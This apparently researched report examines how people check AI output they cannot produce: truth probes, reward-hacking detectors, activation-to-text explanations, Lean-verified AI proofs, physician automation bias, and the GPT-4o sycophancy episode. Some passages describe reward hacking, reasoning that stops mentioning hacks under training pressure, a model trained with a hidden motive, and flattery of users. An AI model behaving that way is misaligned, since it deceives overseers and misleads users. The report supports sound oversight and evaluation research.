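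1. Write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activations from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last.
4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible on average, where p⁺ is the probability it gives the "yes" version and p⁻ the probability it gives the "no" version.

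L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition. The second term, the confidence loss, rules this out because it is zero only when at least one probability is 0. The confidence loss alone would also be zero if a probe gave both versions a probability of 0, which the consistency loss prevents. The total loss is zero only when one version gets 1 and the other gets 0.

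Suppose a probe gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.2. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that gives 0.5 to both. The method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. Here the average is 0.85, so it answers "yes".

Reversing every answer a probe gives can leave its loss just as low. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both as it was and with its answers reversed, and kept the higher score. This requires an answer key, but they also describe a way to choose between the two without one.

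Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one answer, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions before the real one, to try to make the models continue the pattern. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method is meant to exploit this kind of gap between a model's output and its internals, but the wrong answers did not have this effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

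### What else passes the consistency test

Properties other than truth also behave consistently. If most people believe that cats are mammals, only a minority can believe that they aren't, so a probe for popular opinion would also have a low loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can have zero loss. For example, let h be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h always gives one version 1 and the other 0, so its loss is zero. They also proved, using a slightly corrected loss, that any probe can be turned into another that has the same loss but sorts the questions in any way one chooses.

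The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A simple weighted sum may not be able to express most of them. In practice, the probe that training finds depends on which differences stand out in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that step 3 removes the most prominent difference, and that the method then implicitly assumes the next most prominent one is truth.

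Farquhar and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. They used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a large Google DeepMind model. When they randomly added "banana" or "shed" to the end of each text, the accuracy of the label-free methods fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In another test, each text included a randomly chosen opinion from a supposed expert called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

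In a third test, the model had to classify texts by topic. In the examples, Alice answered correctly except when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her answer to the final question, but when that question was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer she would have given. These probes still did well on other topics, so they had not failed at classification in general.

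A probe that reports Alice's view resembles the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in better methods, since representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. They also mention a simpler explanation for the second test, which is that the probe may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer.

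The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised a related objection in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues report that the pair found that contrast-consistent search sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth. The statements in a novel, for example, can be consistent with one another and still be false.

Probes trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But nobody has a settled procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know, and people could not label many of the statements that matter most.

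### From easy questions to harder ones

Researchers could instead train a probe on easy questions, where people can supply the labels, and use it on harder ones. This works only if the model represents truth in much the same way for both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", but on several topics they did notably worse on the pairs joined by "or".

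*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on tasks further from simple facts. Probes trained on factual statements carried over well to other tasks that required recalling facts, but much less well to most tasks that required counting them. In arithmetic, performance dropped quickly once an expression had more than one operation. In at least one counting task, the activations separated true statements from false ones, but along a different direction from the one the probe had learned. Even probes trained on the counting task itself did worse when the lists had three items.

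Anyone can count three items, so these probes failed long before the questions became too hard for people. Even if a probe scored well on questions that people answer correctly, we could not tell whether it resembled a direct translator or a human simulator, because the two agree on those questions. Questions that people commonly get wrong are more informative. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around such misconceptions. With a standard prompt, the label-free methods did poorly on Chinchilla. They improved when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally, although that instruction does not change what the model learned in training.

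Cheating may be easier to detect than falsehood. The company Goodfire reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that it found an internal signal accompanying reward hacking and built probes that can detect it while a model works. Such a probe could warn a judge that a program passed its tests by a trick. It probably would not catch a mistake the model made while trying to do the task properly.

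### Teaching the judge what the model has learned

Interpretability can also be used to make the judge more competent. This could help when an answer depends on a concept the judge lacks.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its activations for concepts that were new to people and could be taught to them. Like a truth probe, their method represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. It finds candidate directions by mathematical optimisation. The researchers then showed four top grandmasters chess positions that typified these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

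Four players are enough to show that people can learn something from a model's internals, but too few to estimate reliably how much. Because the method selects teachable concepts, the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The grandmasters could also trust AlphaZero because it wins games, whereas a new concept in physics would have no such record of success.

Human concepts may fit some parts of a model better than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which the researchers credit with the model's superior play. If other capable systems are similar, a direct translator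 would have to explain representations that people have no ready words for.

### Translating activations into text

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which describes a method for producing such explanations as ordinary text. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Both earn a higher reward the closer the recreated activation is to the original, so the description has to carry much of the original's information. For example, when Claude was completing a couplet, the description showed that Claude already planned to end the line with "rabbit".

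Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. An AI auditor had to find the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method's descriptions and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

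The descriptions can also be wrong. One said that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. A reader can catch such an error by looking at the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is harder to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge in the full paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. If a false phrase reliably accompanied a certain pattern of activations, the second copy could use it to recreate the pattern as easily as a true one.

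Anthropic deals with this by looking for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and by seeking confirmation from other methods. One method that could provide this confirmation is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present early results from an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The text method also requires a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation. As of May, this made it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

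Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors look for misbehaviour, and a model can give a wrong answer without misbehaving. The team has also moved away from its long-standing aim of explaining models completely, towards work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

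### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. If a model writes that it will fake a test result because the real calculation is too hard, the judge learns of the flaw without understanding the calculation. This works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

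Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), analyses a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Language associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the increase. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

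Training a model to avoid setting off a truth probe or a cheating detector would carry a similar risk, because the model might stop producing the signal but continue the behaviour.

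## The AI-produced mathematics of 2026 as a natural test

In mathematics, people can sometimes judge a model's output without relying on its explanations or examining its internals, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. In 2026 mathematicians came to depend on these checks because AI systems produced proofs faster than people could read them, and some proofs were too long for anyone to read.

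### Results from February to December

In February OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct, but it no longer thought another was correct, though it had been confident about it, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Specialists were still reviewing several others.

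On 1 August OpenAI announced ten new results in fields from coding theory to quantum information. According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, an internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated the results into Lean.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published manuscripts on roughly one in eleven. On 7 October it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other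 two relied on.

The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, points out that none of the three manuscripts had Lean code, although about 45% of all the manuscripts did. A proof checker would have caught a sign error. But a single error is weak evidence that manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable, because an error placed at random would probably have been in one of the 55% without Lean code.

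Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released no paper. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and he estimated that a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that nobody has read the code. At five seconds a line, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to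 read it all.

On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a kind of rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long and that the machine check succeeded.

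### How a formal proof checker works

Lean is a programming language and a program that checks proofs. A small component, the *kernel*, does the checking. In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a line of a proof applies this procedure to an earlier result, the kernel checks that the result is A before accepting B. If A is a statement about all whole numbers and the earlier result covers only the even ones, the kernel rejects the line. A long proof consists of many small steps of this kind.

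A reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote a proof, human or AI, or the parts of Lean that help people write proofs, because the kernel checks every finished proof. To know whether a theorem is true, the reader has to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem.

The axioms are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second permits choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and the third permits treating equivalent objects as equal. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, but Lean records this as an extra assumption. A reader can use Lean to list every assumption behind a theorem, and so can detect an unproved step even among millions of lines.

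The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that his team pushed a fix for the kernel within an hour of the report.

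The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But soon afterwards, OpenAI helped Lean's developers look for more kernel bugs, and the independent checker nanoda caught every one they found.

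*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy supervision from the programmer Joachim Breitner. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent, and Lean's original kernel checked that proof. The software that runs con-leche could still have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur.

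Some mathematicians feared that an AI system might exploit a bug in Lean instead of proving what its user asked for. At the time of writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody had told it to.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses what a mathematician meant. According to Lean's manual, a successful check is meaningful only if the reader believes that the formal statement matches the intended one and trusts the people who wrote the imported libraries.

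Buzzard's blog gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People discover a mistake like this when they try to prove the statement and fail.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might write it like this:

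for every even n > 2, there are p and q such that (p is prime and q is prime) → p + q = n

The arrow means "if … then". If p and q are both 4, the condition in brackets is false because 4 is not prime, and logic counts an "if … then" statement with a false condition as true. Lean would therefore accept a proof a few lines long that has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. The correct version has "and" in place of the arrow. A person like Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced of a false theory, could run Lean and see it accept this proof without being able to tell that the statement was trivially true.

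Such errors occur in practice. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, cites an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems. The audit listed 4,833 findings, including empty theorems, statements with counterexamples and unreliable axioms. All of this material had passed the machine check.

How hard a statement is to check depends on the definitions it uses. The Riemann hypothesis needs few, and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained a version that experts had vetted. But a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

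The company Axiom had its AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms. Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully, and considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. If a wrong definition left a group off the list, the theorem could not be proved, because the list would be incomplete. But a proof could still exist if a definition were so broad that it let in groups that do not belong.

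Mistakes in definitions can spread because later theorems build on earlier ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal languages but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think doing it poorly would probably cause lasting damage.

Lean code can also correctly prove a weaker result than the one in the accompanying paper. Among 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main result. One paper presented a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

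### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask about a proof in Lean. Volunteers used them to check the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the volunteers had answered all four by 21 November.

| Question | What the volunteers did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what it should? | They used the statement in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
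| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | They put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. |

Only the first question requires understanding what the Riemann hypothesis says, and none requires following the proof. The other questions still take work. Anthropic had earlier produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while compiling it. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

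The checkers worked on an exported copy of the Riemann proof that contained no runnable code, so a malicious program hidden in the original could not have interfered with them. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check on university servers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that the checker nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results they depended on. Rubinstein ran these tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the scripts are public, so people who distrust Claude can repeat the tests.

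On 25 November, Claude and a team at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and six kernels accepted it. At five seconds a line, a person could read it in about 106 hours, but understanding why a line of Lean is there takes much more effort than reading it.

Explaining the proof is going more slowly. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide, which reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but does not fully prove any of them. Mathematicians can therefore be sure the theorem is true while hardly anyone can say why. Philosophers disagree about how much a person in that position knows or understands.

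### What human readers added to the ten results

OpenAI's ten results from August had both Lean proofs and a ten-chapter manuscript. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports on individual chapters and found no confirmed substantive error in a main result.

The reports behind this finding vary greatly in depth. One reviewer of the first chapter recalculated a central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive every estimate. Three chapters had only one report each. Sienicki and Sienicki also organised the project and took part in some of the reviews, so they were partly assessing their own work.

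One of those reviews mistakenly objected to a condition in the sixth chapter, which concerns games that players repeat many times in parallel. The condition requires the average probability of failure to exceed a threshold, and the manuscript marks failure with a bar over a letter. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the condition into one about the probability of success. The reviewers might even have found a counterexample to the altered condition, but OpenAI had not written that condition. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

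The eighth chapter proves an upper limit on the volume of certain convex shapes. Neither of its two reviewers confirmed an error. One asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several steps were too compressed to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete". OpenAI's Lean repository lists a complete formal proof of the result, so the doubts concern the manuscript's argument rather than the truth of the formal theorem.

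To keep such questions apart, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three claims:

- The *formal claim* is the statement that Lean checked.
- The *published claim* is the theorem that the manuscript states and argues for.
- The *advertised claim* is the achievement that the announcement describes, including its novelty and importance.

Lean verifies the formal claim, but someone has to compare that claim with the published one. Judging the advertised claim also requires knowledge of earlier research. Reviewers of the fifth chapter, for example, thought the theorem was very probably correct but wanted a clearer account of which methods were new.

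The distinction helps with a dispute over the fourth chapter, which concerns a way of building an algebra from a group. Alain Connes conjectured around 1980 that if two groups meet certain conditions and produce the same algebra, they must be the same group. OpenAI's model constructed different groups with the same algebra and proved this in 37,000 lines of Lean.

According to 梦晨, J. L. Nielsen objected a day later that one of the groups did not meet the conditions. Nielsen suggested three possible reasons Lean had accepted the proof anyway. The code might define a condition differently from the original, it might establish the condition for only part of the group, or its group might not be the one that OpenAI's text described. In each case, the formal claim would not match the published one.

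According to the audit's only report on this chapter, the main construction is sound. A researcher named Zhou, working separately from OpenAI but with help from its model GPT-5.6 Sol, found another pair of groups that refutes the conjecture. The advertised claim that the conjecture is false therefore no longer depends on OpenAI's code. OpenAI's formal theorem also states that there is an infinite family of such groups, which Zhou's pair does not establish.

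Later research also supported the seventh chapter, on how hard it is to find the closest point of a grid in n dimensions. Under standard assumptions, OpenAI's theorem rules out any efficient method that guarantees an answer within a factor of n^(1/400) of the best one. Song's later theorem raised the factor to nearly n^(1/8). With a million dimensions, these factors are about 1.035 and 5.6. A method that guaranteed the smaller factor would also guarantee the larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, provided that both define the problem the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this the strongest outside support for any of the ten results.

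### When Lean checks a different argument

A formal proof can also differ from the accompanying written proof. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that keeps revising a translation until Lean accepts it may replace a faulty step with a valid one. The theorem is then proved, but the written proof may still contain the fault.

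Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This result applies to methods that must work on every possible text. It does not measure how often translations of real papers go wrong, though their examples show that some do.

The mismatch matters little to someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but much more to a mathematician who wants to learn the method or reuse a step, because Lean has not checked the text they are reading.

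### How mathematicians check work in progress

Most AI-written arguments that mathematicians meet in their daily work have no Lean proof. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically. Idrissi finds that the models' objections often save time, but does not treat their agreement as confirmation because their errors are not independent. Agreement among jurors is likewise weaker evidence when their errors are correlated.

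Idrissi worries most about mistakes surrounded by sensible mathematics, such as an unstated added hypothesis or a theorem applied where its conditions do not hold. Finding them takes expertise, and polished writing can make them harder to notice. Idrissi also wants audits to continue after a system has earned a good reputation, because an update or an unfamiliar subject could change its reliability.

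AI models can also look for errors in human work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. An expert could then check the disputed passages first instead of reading all 940 pages in order.

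Other mathematicians now use AI systems to translate papers they wrote themselves into Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. Checking the formal statement is easier for them than it would be with a stranger's proof, because they know what they meant to prove, but they still have to be able to read it in Lean.

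### Fields without a checker

The Riemann proof is the clearest case so far of people correctly judging an AI output that none of them could have produced or even read. They succeeded because they could state the question exactly in advance and a machine could check whether each step followed from the previous ones. Few questions outside mathematics meet both conditions.

Pagel reports that on 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate theory of quantum gravity, developed over months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. A proof checker could in principle confirm that the theory's equations follow from its assumptions, but testing whether the equations describe nature takes observation or experiment.

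Sienicki and Sienicki are preparing similar projects on AI-generated work in physics, chemistry and biology, and expect formal deduction to settle much less in those fields. A physicist has to judge whether a model's approximations hold in the situation being studied. In biology, a derivation can be flawless and still describe a mechanism that no organism uses. Reviewers would therefore have to judge the underlying assumptions, which an AI system might know more about than they do.

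Software falls between mathematics and these sciences. A checker can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but many users cannot state in advance everything they want a program to do. If the specification omits something, the proof can pass and the program may still do something nobody wanted, which is the same problem as the wrong arrow in Goldbach's conjecture. Researchers have not even agreed on what statement they would need to prove to show that a new AI system is safe.

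## Records of real use in medicine, science and consumer products

In fields without a proof checker, some AI errors get through because nobody looks for them. Lawyers have filed briefs citing court decisions that a chatbot invented, which anyone with access to a legal database could have discovered within minutes. Requiring lawyers to look up every citation would solve that problem, but it would not help someone who studies an answer carefully and still can't see what is wrong with it. Reports of AI mistakes often leave out what people did before they accepted an output, so it can be hard to tell whether they failed to check or checked and missed the error.

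### Physicians who received wrong advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. Its first-choice diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

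Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show how well the physicians would have done without it. The averages also include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors in the advice lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses on the other three by about 29 points, to roughly 62%. Some of those correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never saw the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

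A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This extra information may have led physicians to look again and find errors they were already able to recognise, or they may have just deferred to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT.

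More expertise seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. A correct AI answer with a written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points. A wrong answer lowered it by 21.1 points with an explanation and by 14.6 points without one.

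In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs, and wrong suggestions barely affected their accuracy. However, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so there were few correct diagnoses for wrong suggestions to change. The physicians also did not follow many correct suggestions. The AI system was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help their first diagnosis was right in only about 33%. A comparison with medical students on the same task is more informative. The students followed the AI system more often than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

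Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The very experienced radiologists could presumably have rated most of these images correctly on their own, so much of their drop in accuracy probably came from trusting the suggestions too much.

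The form of the advice can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. When that diagnosis was wrong, they repeated it about 30% of the time. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses repeated a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. These rates come from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases were not all the same across formats.

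Spitzer and colleagues think the written reasoning helped radiologists find GPT-4's errors. Readers would need enough knowledge to check that reasoning, which could explain why explanations made wrong advice more harmful to laypeople. A trial with 111 novice medical students fits this account. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly help.

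### Exam answers that experts had approved

Experts can also approve wrong answers written by other experts. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions meant to be too hard for AI models. Its makers kept only questions that leading models got wrong. Expert reviewers then assessed these questions, but they did not have to verify the full explanation behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

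In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published an audit of 321 chemistry and biology questions, which it conducted with its own AI system and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only about five atoms of this element, and calculations predict that it is a solid.

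Accepting only questions that models failed probably made the problem worse, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 90% of the others. The filter then keeps 95 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 34%.

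Soon after the exam's release, Scale AI, one of the organisations behind it, had offered rewards for reports of serious errors. In reply to the audit, the maintainers arranged another review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. They said the figure would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count an answer as disputed, which was close to FutureHouse's approach. They also argued that other expert-level tests show similar disagreement, and that physicians often disagree about complex questions. A disputed answer may therefore still be right.

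In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then checked the whole exam with the help of experts and AI models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. They sorted the possible faults into 19 types. Five concern the question, four concern the answer, and ten concern the accompanying explanation, which can be faulty even when the answer is right.

Experts fixed the 1,143 revised questions once they took the time, so the original reviewers might have caught many of those flaws with a longer check. But many of the 689 undecided questions remained unsettled even after a longer check. Some needed specialists the team did not have, and experts still disagreed on others. The team was also cautious about questions in fields where correctness is hard to establish, so 689 probably overstates how many nobody could settle.

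Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. The models had apparently been right on many of those questions when the official answer was wrong. However, AI models also helped with the checking. Experts made the final decisions, but some corrections may have come from the models' own suggestions. An experiment that scored human judges against the original answers would have counted some correct judgments as mistakes.

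### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

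Part of the cause was a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer to a better one. This signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

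Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured flattery. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

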